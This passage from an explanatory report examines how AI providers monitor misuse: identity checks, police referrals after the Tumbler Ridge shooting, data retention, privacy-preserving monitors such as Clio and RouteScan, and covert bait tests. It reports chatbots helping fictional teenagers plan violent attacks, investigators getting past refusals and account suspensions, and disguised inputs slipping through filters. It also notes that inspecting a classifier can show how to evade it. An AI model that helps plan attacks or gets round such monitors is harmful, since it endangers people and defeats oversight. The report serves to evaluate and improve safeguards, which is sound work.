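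A monitor should treat a request for help avoiding a ban as a signal in its own right. A provider could also limit what new accounts can do, so that a banned customer's replacement account is less useful than the original. Honest new customers would face the same limits.

### Checking who the customer is

A know-your-customer check can make replacement accounts more expensive, and it can help with requests whose danger depends on who is asking. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A classifier that sees only the question can't tell whether it comes from a vaccine researcher or from someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to recognise.

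Wybitul proposes sorting sensitive answers into categories with different access requirements. In an illustrative scheme for pathogen biology, anyone could get basic knowledge, users with verified identities could get protocols for CRISPR (a gene-editing method), and users with a biosafety certificate could get answers about viral surface proteins. By default, the model would refuse restricted questions from users without the required credentials. This would make it harder to split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions, because each restricted question would need the right credentials.

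Existing identity services charge less than $2 per person, according to Wybitul. Checking a million customers would cost less than $2 million, but a provider could check only those who ask for restricted material. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect 0.85% of queries. This figure understates the burden on biologists, who might face the check throughout the day.

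These checks are easiest to justify where the provider would otherwise refuse, because a legitimate researcher who is already being refused loses nothing and gains a way to get an answer. Requiring checks for material that is now freely available is harder to justify, because it takes access away from people who have done nothing wrong.

Some of those people couldn't pass the check. Certificates that exist in one country may have no equivalent in another, and an independent researcher may have no institution to vouch for them. Wybitul suggests manual approval for people who face such barriers, which would help but require staff. The checks would also attach real names to sensitive questions, creating risks of surveillance and leaks.

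Wybitul's proposed scheme hasn't been tried, so it's unknown how many abusers it would stop. Checking a passport doesn't establish what a customer intends to do, and a verified customer can share an account or have a key stolen. The provider would still have to monitor verified accounts, but a ban would be more effective against someone who couldn't easily get another identity.

Identity checks can also correct a provider's mistakes. OpenAI uses software to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18 and gives them a more restricted service. Bot Mutiny reports that adults the software misclassifies can prove their age through Persona, a verification company.

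### Tumbler Ridge and the decision to call the police

OpenAI's automatic system flagged the shooter's first account eight months before the attack, after conversations about gun violence. According to O'Leary, a human review covered whether the user had broken the rules and whether OpenAI should tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

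On 10 February 2026, the shooter killed eight people. Bot Mutiny's *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) lists the victims as the shooter's mother and stepbrother, an educational assistant and five pupils aged 12 or 13. The 18-year-old shooter then died by suicide.

About a dozen OpenAI employees had reviewed the account, and some had wanted to contact the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described in the law firm Edelson's article *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September 2026. The province cites whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal and alleges that Altman and other leaders overruled safety staff who had recommended reporting the account.

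This allegation and OpenAI's explanation could both be true, since employees may have wanted to report a case that fell short of the company's written threshold. It is less clear whether a report would have changed anything. The province asserts that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*), but the police would have had to find grounds to act and then reduce a danger that lasted for eight months. By deciding not to report the case, OpenAI removed any chance of that.

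OpenAI has since made its test more flexible. It still refers cases that show an imminent and credible risk to others, but it no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the shooter's first account under the new rules. In the letter, O'Leary also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of repeat offenders and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automatic systems.

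OpenAI had begun refining the criteria several months before the letter, so the work had probably started before the shooting. A provider that loosens its criteria for calling the police should also review the accounts it banned under the old criteria, since some of those closed cases might now lead to a report.

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times, but it gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to arrests or charges (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The total can't show whether the new rules work. By comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of the year to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child exploitation cases. Software can match a known abuse image against a database, but a person has to judge whether a violent conversation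 is a plan, a fantasy or fiction.

A referral can lead to the detention of the person reported, as it did in a disputed case in Brazil. Police arrested a farmer on suspicion of planning to kill his young son and attack officers, which he had allegedly discussed with ChatGPT for two months. According to Rijo, OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which sent it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before his release with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

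It isn't clear whether this referral was a mistake or saved a child's life. The lawyer's objection is reasonable either way. A message can look different if the chatbot suggested the idea or was writing a story with the user, so investigators need both sides of the conversation.

Canada's government responded with Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. It would require operators of regulated chatbots to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and to direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. According to the law firm Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026), operators would also have to publish their criteria, "if any", for telling the police about such risks, and statistics on the reports they make. The words "if any" suggest that an operator could choose to have none.

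Critics still expect the bill to increase reporting. An *Epoch Times* article on the bill's AI provisions argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3% of global revenue would push companies to monitor more conversations and disclose more of them to the police. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search or seizure, a privacy right, among the rights that the bill may affect.

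The critics have a point that companies have an incentive to over-report, with or without the bill. A company that fails to report a future killer may face a lawsuit and worldwide publicity, while a needless report may harm only one person whom the public never hears about. Publishing the number of reports would do little to correct this. Operators would also need to publish how many of their reports the police found baseless, which they can learn only from the police.

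## Limiting what the monitor reads and keeps

Nearly all customers whose text a monitor reads have done nothing wrong. A provider can protect these customers by storing less of their text or letting fewer people see it, but some of these protections also make abusers harder to catch.

### Four privacy questions

A customer who asks whether a service is private could mean any of these:

- Does a machine read the text?
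- Does the provider store it after answering?
- Does a person read it?
- Does another company or a government get it?

Anthropic stores text sent to its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, for 30 days and checks it with software. But according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, its staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A few approved reviewers can open one in certain cases, such as after an automatic flag, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

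Most enforcement probably involves no human reading. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of the year. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 1.9 million hours, the work of about 1,800 people at 40 hours a week for six months.

It matters which company holds the text, as Amazon's terms for Claude Fable 5 show. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), AWS at first required customers to share their text with Anthropic, although text sent to earlier models had stayed with AWS. The security research firm Securosis complained that AWS had gone from a neutral broker to a "passthrough". AWS now keeps the text without sharing it with Anthropic, so a bank that has approved AWS but not Anthropic to hold its data could accept the terms.

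### What zero data retention leaves possible

Zero data retention restricts what a provider stores, but the provider must still hold a prompt in memory briefly for the model to answer it, and a classifier or activation probe can read it there. OpenRouter's *Red Teaming* explains that such classifiers can flag prompts even when a customer has full zero data retention.

Zero-retention agreements also have exceptions. Under Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company may keep flagged text for up to two years, even if the customer has such an agreement. Some features need to store data to work. Batch processing keeps data for 29 days, and uploaded files stay until they expire or the customer deletes them. Anthropic doesn't block zero-retention customers from using these features, so a developer could start storing confidential text without realising it.

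The main drawback of not keeping conversations is that the provider can't re-examine them later. After banning an account, it can't search last month's traffic for the instructions that account used, and it can run a better classifier only on new requests. If a customer appeals, the provider may have a score but no conversation to check it against. The customer can supply its own logs, but an abuser could edit them first.

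The provider can still keep some information about an account without keeping its text. The running score described earlier needs only yesterday's total and today's score, and the component checklist needs only a row of ones and zeros. A provider could delete each prompt after scoring it and still notice an account that sends a mildly suspicious request every day.

This works only for patterns that the provider already knew to score. A list of scores would not have shown that thousands of accounts linked to Alibaba were sending the same instruction. Storing a hash of each instruction would reveal exact copies, but changing one word produces a different hash. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, would also reveal near copies. But much of the original text can be recovered from them. Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly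 (*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, 2023).

Scores are sensitive too, because they can suggest that someone was interested in explosives or self-harm. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives limits of two years for flagged text and seven years for its scores. A customer could therefore have a damaging score on file for five years after the provider deleted the only evidence that might show it was wrong.

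To explain why it needs to store text, Anthropic gives the examples of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt until one works and a long espionage or extortion campaign. Storing text for a few hours would often be enough to catch the variations, so the campaign is the better argument for keeping it for 30 days. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* describes someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Both are routine questions for IT staff, and separate scores for the two conversations might not show that they concern the same target.

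### How long the main providers keep text

The table covers business customers who use the models through an API or a cloud platform. The Google Cloud row applies only to models that Google does not designate as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI". The Microsoft figures come from an employee's answer on the company's forum (Singh, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*) and may have changed since.

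| Service | Usual storage of text | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Up to two years if flagged; zero retention by agreement, but not normally for Covered Models |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm; zero retention for approved customers |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days | None listed for abuse monitoring |
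| Google Cloud | None for abuse monitoring unless a classifier detects suspicious activity | Up to 90 days after that |
| AWS Bedrock, for Claude Fable models | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for eligible customers until 31 December 2026 |
| Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Up to 30 days | None for customers approved for modified abuse monitoring |

Anthropic describes its default retention policy in two ways. It tells API customers that it deletes text within 30 days, but says in its developer documentation that it doesn't retain conversations by default, except for Covered Models. A law firm would have to ask Anthropic which applies to its account.

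Customers can at least keep their text from being stored by accident when they use a Covered Model. Both Anthropic and AWS reject a request if the model requires storage and the customer's settings forbid it. On Anthropic's platform, a customer can allow storage in one workspace and keep zero retention in the others.

OpenAI's zero retention is conditional too. OpenAI scans images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any that its classifier flags for manual review. After giving a customer written notice, it can also make a model ineligible for that customer's zero retention. Under its "Safety Retention" terms, staff may then read the customer's flagged text. Under a different arrangement, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise.

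### Leaving the text with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that look for patterns across many requests without giving their staff the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one called Private Safety Processing:

1. The customer's text goes into storage that the customer controls, or into OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys.
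2. OpenAI's software examines related requests together.
3. If it detects a risk, OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity, and the customer gets the full alert.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act. The customer can investigate in its own logs and choose whether to share text in an appeal.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which software checks a rolling window of traffic stored in the customer's cloud account and sends flags to the customer's own reviewers. Anthropic developed it with more than 100 customers, many in regulated industries. Some of these customers handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and already have staff cleared to read it.

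This arrangement should work well for a bank with a dishonest employee or a stolen API key, because the bank wants to catch the abuser. It works badly if the customer is the abuser, because the alert then warns them. Vetting customers reduces this risk. Until the new system is ready, Anthropic is offering zero retention on its Fable models to eligible customers for their own internal business applications, a condition that should exclude most resellers.

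When abuse is rare, most flags are false alarms, and a provider that can't read the text must either trust the customer's explanation or act without checking. Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate.

### Summaries that hide individuals

A provider can also show its staff what groups of customers are doing without showing them anyone's conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes a system of the same name that Anthropic built to do this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information.

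Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 synthetic conversations whose topics they knew. It reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. The test didn't measure how well Clio finds abuse. But Clio did help Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, even though no single conversation looked like a violation.

Clio is less useful for finding one dangerous person because it discards small groups. To ban the spammers, Anthropic also had to know which accounts were in the group. Anthropic therefore lets a small number of authorised staff trace Clio's results back to accounts for safety work, which gives customers less anonymity than they have in its published research. Anthropic's *Commercial Customers* help pages still list an article on how Clio protects user data.

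Clio's protections can also fail. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) tested an attack in which someone adds conversations written to make Clio group them with a victim's and reveal the victim's details in its description of the group. An attacker who knew a synthetic patient's basic demographics and one symptom could extract the patient's medical history in 39% of cases.

Google researchers proposed a successor, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. The limit makes attacks like this much harder, but it also rules out finding a lone abuser, because the result would be almost the same without that person's conversation.

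Another successor to Clio keeps the link to individual accounts. In 2025 Anthropic described monitoring its computer-use tool by summarising each interaction and then summarising the summaries. Reviewers can start with a short overview and open the original text only when something looks wrong. They read less this way, but the provider still has to store the text.

### Watching the hardware instead of the text

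Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each layer contains many small networks (the experts) and the model sends each token to only a few of them. Different prompts use different experts, and busier experts use more threads, the parallel strands of work on a GPU. *ROUTESCAN* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these thread counts could identify harmful prompts.

RouteScan counts the threads that each expert uses while the model reads the prompt, then converts the counts in each layer to shares:

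expert's share = expert's threads / all experts' threads in that layer

If four experts use 100, 50, 50 and 0 threads, their shares are 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0. RouteScan also measures how evenly the work spreads across each layer. It keeps the measurements that best separate harmful from harmless prompts across several datasets, gives each one a weight, and adds them up to get a risk score.

Lv and colleagues tried this on four open models and two types of GPU. They trained the detector on several sets of harmful prompts and tested it on a set left out of training. The harmless prompts were copies of the harmful ones with the dangerous words replaced. AUC ranged from 0.919 to 0.999, so RouteScan usually scored the harmful prompts higher than the harmless ones.

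RouteScan's accuracy at a fixed threshold ranged from 84.6% to 98.5%. Even at 98.5%, if the errors fell equally on harmful and harmless prompts, it would wrongly flag about 15,000 of every million harmless ones. Ordinary prompts may be easier to clear than these close copies, but RouteScan seems better suited to choosing what to check further than to banning customers. It also measures only how the model processes the prompt, so it would miss harm that appears only in the answer.

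The thread counts still reveal something about the text. Lv and colleagues trained an attack model to reconstruct prompts that were based on synthetic medical notes, and it recovered none of the exact names, dates or other sensitive fields. But simpler classifiers could partly predict whether a prompt concerned a severe illness (AUC 0.765) or cancer (AUC 0.725). In a harder version of the test, the severity classifier did no better than chance, but the cancer classifier still had an AUC of 0.746.

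RouteScan is meant for an outside regulator. The host still processes the text, but gives the regulator only the thread counts. The regulator could then audit a provider without reading its customers' conversations, if it could trust the host to report the counts honestly.

### Running the classifier inside a protected area

Confidential computing protects text from the company that operates the computer. The processor keeps a protected area of memory encrypted, so that other software on the machine can't read it. A provider could run both the model and a misuse classifier there:

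1. The hardware produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which code is running in the protected area.
2. The customer's software checks that this is the code the provider promised to run.
3. It encrypts the prompt so that only the protected area can read it.
4. The model answers, and the classifier scores the exchange.
5. The answer leaves in encrypted form for the customer, and the provider receives only the score or an alert.

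The classifier processes the same text as an ordinary one, so it should be just as accurate. The extra computing time can be small. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu et al., 2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical language-model queries, and almost none for larger models and longer texts. The test did not include a misuse classifier.

Keeping the text encrypted even during the calculation would protect it further but has been far slower. In *PUMA* (2023), Dong and colleagues split the data between several computers so that none could read it alone. Their system took about five minutes to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter model.

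Protected areas aren't perfectly secure. In 2025 the TEE.fail attack extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the host always has. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists other unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates. Updating the classifier changes the attested code, so customers have to decide whether to trust the new version. They might want to inspect the classifier first, but an abusive customer could use the inspection to learn how to evade it.

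### Whether users of powerful models should expect privacy

The argument for expecting no privacy is that these models can help people do serious harm. Banks already watch payments for signs of money laundering, and customers accept this as a condition of having an account. Someone who wants more privacy can use a weaker model or run an open-weight one at home. Anthropic applies part of this reasoning by requiring storage only for its Covered Models. In a risk report quoted by Channel Insider, Anthropic expected the requirement to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" but considered it essential.

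Lawyers have a strong objection to monitoring, because a conversation with a client can lose its legal protection if an outsider has access to it. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that a defendant's conversations with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose them to others. The defendant had used Claude without a lawyer's direction, so the ruling doesn't settle what happens when a law firm uses a model under a confidentiality agreement.

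Doctors also have a duty of confidentiality, but this doesn't always require zero retention. Anthropic offers healthcare organisations a separate arrangement under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, with encryption, access controls and audit logs. Organisations that use it don't need zero retention as well, according to Anthropic. Even so, a patient might reasonably object to a stranger at an AI company reading a flagged conversation.

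Journalists have more to fear from storage itself, because a stored draft could identify a confidential source, and a government investigating a leak could demand the draft from the provider. Companies with trade secrets also worry that an AI lab's staff might see plans for a product that would compete with the lab's own.

Monitoring could also burden a hospital or law firm more than a determined abuser. The abuser can move to an open-weight model and accept somewhat weaker capabilities, while the hospital or law firm may find it much harder to switch.

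Letting machines read everything is much easier to justify than storing it or letting people read it. A classifier that checks a legal memo without keeping a copy does the client little harm, while a stored copy can leak or end up in court. A provider can reasonably require some storage for the most dangerous capabilities, especially if the text stays with the customer. Having people routinely read unflagged conversations would be hard to justify.

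### Legal duties in the EU and the US

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to monitoring that involves personal data. A provider needs a lawful basis, such as a legitimate interest in preventing abuse. It must tell people what it does with their data, use no more data than necessary, and keep the data only as long as necessary. Large-scale monitoring may also require a formal assessment of privacy risks.

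A business customer usually decides why personal data goes to the model, and the provider processes it on the customer's behalf. OpenAI (2024) lists "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" among the services it provides on this basis. A provider that used the data for its own purposes could take on more direct legal responsibility to the people the data is about.

The GDPR also limits fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. An automatic ban could count as one if someone's livelihood depended on the account, and that person might then have a right to human review. A provider that can't read the text would need the customer's help to do the review.

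The EU's Digital Services Act forbids governments from requiring hosting services to monitor everything, and requires hosts to give reasons when they restrict a user. It isn't settled whether an inference API counts as a hosting service. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but doesn't require them to read every prompt. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and that the law on it is less developed than the technology.

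The US has no single equivalent of the GDPR. Several laws cover parts of the problem:

- Federal law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find, but doesn't require them to search for it.
- The Wiretap Act and the Stored Communications Act restrict the interception and disclosure of communications. Exceptions cover consent, protecting the service and some emergencies, but courts have not settled how all of these rules apply to conversations with AI.
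- HIPAA governs health information held by healthcare organisations and the companies that process it for them.
- The Federal Trade Commission can take action against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. State laws add further duties.

A court can also override a provider's deletion policy. OpenAI normally deletes API text from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep the text. In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep such text during a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*. The order didn't affect text sent under zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored it.

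### Testing the monitor without reading customers' text

Bait tests can measure detection without anyone reading real customers' conversations. The provider only has to tell the testers which of the planted accounts it flagged and what it did next. The alternative of reading a random sample of unflagged accounts to find missed abusers would expose thousands of innocent customers' text.

Testers can also use bait accounts to measure how much a privacy protection reduces detection. Suppose they run the same slow hacking project from 50 accounts with 30-day storage and 50 with zero retention, and the provider catches 30 of the first group and 18 of the second. Storage would then appear to raise the detection rate on this kind of bait from 36% to 60%. A provider could use such a result to decide whether storage is worth the loss of privacy, or whether keeping scores instead would work almost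 as well.

The same approach works when only the customer can read the text. The testers are the customer, so they can compare what they sent with the alerts they received and with the signals that reached the provider. Planted prompts can also help calibrate a monitor like RouteScan, which needs labelled examples for each combination of model and hardware. Lv and colleagues assume that regulators would get these examples from controlled tests.

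False alarms are harder to measure with planted accounts. Testers can plant harmless lookalikes, such as a vaccine researcher or a security student, but these show only how the monitor treats the kinds of customers the testers thought to imitate. LatchBio found that classifiers flagged malaria control and an Ebola diagnostic test, which testers who didn't know the field could easily have missed.

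Real traffic contains cases that nobody anticipated, and a provider can use it to put an upper limit on the monitor's false positive rate without reading it. If a monitor flags 0.05% of accounts, it wrongly flags at most about 0.05% of the innocent ones, because nearly all accounts are innocent. To find out which flags are wrong, someone still has to review a sample of the flagged accounts or ask the customers.

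## What covert tests of chatbots and other screened services have found

No bait test of an inference provider has been published, so the closest evidence comes from covert tests of chatbots by campaigners and US government investigators. These tests mostly measured what the chatbots answered. Covert tests in other industries measured detection more directly, because the testers could see whether a company shipped a parcel or stopped a bag.

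### Ten chatbots and an invented 13-year-old

In November and December 2025, the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN tested ten popular chatbots. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026), the testers created two accounts for 13-year-olds, one in the US and one in Ireland, and collected 720 responses across 18 scenarios. The scenarios covered school shootings, political assassinations and bombings of places of worship. beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, which reproduces CCDH's summary, says the testers posed as teenagers planning violence, then asked about targets and weapons.

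Eight of the ten chatbots regularly helped users plan violent attacks. On average, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Perplexity helped in every case, Meta AI in 97%, and ChatGPT in 61%. Claude discouraged the attacker in 76% of cases.

Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’* reports that OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading" and said it had since improved its detection and refusals. Google objected that the testers had used an older model and that some of its answers were appropriate. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* also described the study as limited in scope and statistical rigour. The model's age is a good reason not to apply the result to Google's current model, but it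 doesn't make the result wrong for the model people were using at the time.

Meta said it had fixed the problem and that it had contacted police more than 800 times in 2025 about possible school attacks. That number covers all of Meta's services, so it doesn't measure how well the company monitors its chatbot. But it does concern how Meta responds to dangerous users, which the test didn't cover.

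CCDH's summary doesn't mention whether any company flagged, warned or banned a test account. The 720 responses amount to exactly four for each chatbot in each scenario, which weakly suggests that bans didn't prevent the testers from finishing, although they may have replaced some accounts. The testers would not have known if a company had silently flagged an account.

CCDH could have used the same 18 scenarios to test whether OpenAI meets its stated aim of banning dangerous users immediately and keeping them from returning. It would have had to record when each ban came, then try to open another account.

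### Suspensions that didn't stop the testers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, encountered account enforcement when it tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026 without telling the companies. Investigators randomly assigned each platform one of two scenarios, a homemade bomb or an attack on the electrical grid, and tested each platform once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

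Each platform produced a workable plan in less than 12 hours. The investigators checked the plans with experts, including the commander of a fire department's bomb squad. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* notes that the information wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours rather than weeks or months.

Each of the four platforms also refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but GAO got past these safeguards with common techniques. These results are the closest thing to public evidence on account enforcement, and there is little of it. Calculating a detection rate would require knowing how many accounts GAO used on each platform, how many the company suspended, and how soon. GAO also withheld which platform gave which result, and a single trial couldn't establish any platform's detection rate.

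One of the companies discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. About a third had received harmless answers and another third had been refused. In other cases, the model had steered the conversation towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh of GAO said this was "almost showing off their safeguards", according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), but the investigators still got what they wanted.

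The same numbers look worse as a measure of account monitoring. If the prompts came from one account, the model refused that account about 100 times during an attempt to plan an attack. Even a simple count of refusals would have justified having a person review the account early on.

Anthropic objected to GAO's comparison between models. It also said it designs its safeguards assuming that any one of them can fail. All four companies said their products had improved since the test.

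### Alerts that didn't reach parents

ChatGPT's parental alerts are a small version of the process that a bait test checks. Software has to detect that a child may be in danger, and OpenAI then has to tell the parent. A tester who controls the child's and the parent's accounts can see whether the alert arrives.

In October 2026, Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, found that ChatGPT's alerts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders did not work as intended. OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Testers could rule out this objection by confirming that the alerts are active before they start testing.

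CCDH published its own test of ChatGPT in November. Almost none of the promised alerts arrived when a simulated child seemed to be in crisis, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026). ChatGPT's answers were harmful 41% of the time, and 82% of the time when the testers used simple tricks to get around the safeguards.

In a test of alerts, the number of simulated children matters more than the number of answers. In an earlier CCDH test, researchers posed as three 13-year-olds, each with 20 prepared prompts, and collected 1,200 responses from ChatGPT. Vilcarino (2025), in *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time*, reports that more than half were harmful. These responses are a lot of evidence about how ChatGPT answers those 60 prompts, but a test of alerts with the same design would have covered only three children.

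### Influenza DNA by post

Companies that make DNA to order are supposed to look out for customers who want to build a dangerous virus. Many check both the customer and the genetic sequence, but US law didn't require this when Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, tested them in 2023. With the FBI's approval, Esvelt's team ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 companies.

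The order should have looked suspicious. Esvelt (2024) told a US Senate committee that the buyer used a pseudonym, had no ties to influenza research, and claimed to work for an organisation that did no laboratory experiments. The delivery address was an office without laboratory space.

Thirty-six companies shipped the DNA. Together they sent enough to make the virus three times over, so each supplied on average about a twelfth of what one virus needs. The team had also lightly disguised the orders. The University of Nebraska Medical Center quotes the team's conclusion that nearly all the screening in use in October 2023 failed to reject such orders. Abusers of AI models similarly split a harmful project into requests that look innocent.

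Belonging to an industry group that promises to screen orders made little difference. Of the 13 members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, 12 shipped, as did 24 of the 25 other companies. Only one company detected a hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Counting both undelivered orders as detections would double the detection rate, from 2.6% to 5.3%.

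The Engineering Biology Research Consortium's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a more informative test planned for 2024 and 2025. Testers would vary both the customer and the danger of the sequence, then see how companies checked each and followed up. This could show whether a company had reacted to the buyer or to the DNA. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* gives a later first-hand account of having a short piece of the Ebola genome sent to a shared office without being asked any questions.

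### Anonymous companies by email

International rules require the firms that set up companies to check who their customers are, because criminals use anonymous shell companies to hide money. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether firms comply. They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

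They varied the emails at random. Some came from invented customers in low-risk countries such as Norway and New Zealand. Others suggested corruption, with a customer who worked in government procurement in a country known for bribery. Others suggested terrorism, with a customer from a country such as Yemen who worked for a charity in Saudi Arabia. The requests were otherwise similar, so any systematic difference in the replies had to come from the details that changed.

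Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms were less willing to deal with the customer who might be financing terrorism, but often treated the apparently corrupt customer much like any other. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the US and Britain.

Mentioning the international rules in the emails did not make firms more likely to comply, and neither did also mentioning the penalties for breaking them. When an email offered to pay extra for confidentiality, firms were much less likely to ask for certified documents. An inference provider has a similar conflict of interest if its abusive customers spend a lot, so testers could have some bait accounts spend heavily and check whether the provider treats them more leniently.

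The results cover only firms that answered. A firm that never replied may have suspected that the sender was a criminal, or it may have lost the email. Findley and colleagues had some way to distinguish these explanations only because they could compare reply rates for risky and ordinary customers.

### Adverts that break the rules

Social media companies check adverts before publishing them, which makes the checks easy to test without harming anyone. Global Witness, a campaign group, submits adverts that break a platform's rules and withdraws any approved ones before the public sees them.

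In 2022 Global Witness submitted 12 adverts containing hate speech to Facebook in Ethiopia, and Facebook approved them all. Global Witness told the company, which agreed that it should have rejected them. A week later Global Witness submitted two more, and Facebook approved both. The second test was small, but it showed that Facebook was still approving hate speech after admitting the mistake.

Another test that year, run with researchers at New York University, used adverts containing false claims about the US elections. Global Witness reported in *TikTok and Facebook fail to detect election disinformation in the US, while YouTube succeeds* that TikTok approved about 90% of the adverts, while YouTube rejected all of them and suspended the channel behind them. Yet YouTube had approved every advert in a similar test in Brazil. A provider could likewise detect fraud well in English but poorly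 in Portuguese, and a single detection rate for all its bait accounts would hide the difference.

Global Witness repeated the US test in 2024 with eight adverts, replacing some letters with numbers and symbols to fool the filters. TikTok approved four and Facebook one. YouTube initially approved four, but would not publish any until the advertiser supplied formal identification, such as a passport. If the testers had recorded only the first decision, YouTube would have looked as bad as TikTok. Testers of an inference provider would likewise miss any later checks if they recorded only whether the model answered.

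### Fake weapons at airports

US government teams regularly try to carry fake weapons and explosives through airport checkpoints. The detailed results are classified, so the public figures come from leaks. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had succeeded in 67 of 70 attempts, a detection rate of about 4%. One tester set off an alarm, but the officer who patted them down missed a fake explosive taped to their back.

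That attempt shows why testers should record each step separately. The scanner worked but the search that followed failed, so a better scanner wouldn't have helped. Similarly, a better classifier won't help a provider whose reviewers dismiss correct flags.

After the leak, the government reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, and ordered new training for its officers. In 2017, ABC News asked a source familiar with a new round of tests whether the failure rate was about 80%, and the source said it was "in the ballpark". This may be an improvement, but neither the exact figure nor the testers' methods are public.

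### Fake weapons in real X-ray images

Covert tests like these are expensive, and most officers rarely face one. Airports also use a cheaper method, called threat image projection, which tests officers during their normal work:

1. Software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag.
2. The officer decides whether the bag contains a threat.
3. The machine tells the officer that the threat was fictional, whether or not the officer spotted it.
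4. The officer checks the original image, in case the bag also contains a real weapon.
5. The software records the result, and supervisors can calculate a detection rate for each officer.

The method tests only how well officers read images, not whether they search a bag properly afterwards or whether someone could bypass the scanner with a weapon. Officers may also learn to recognise the pictures in the library, or notice that a projected gun looks slightly unnatural, which would inflate their scores.

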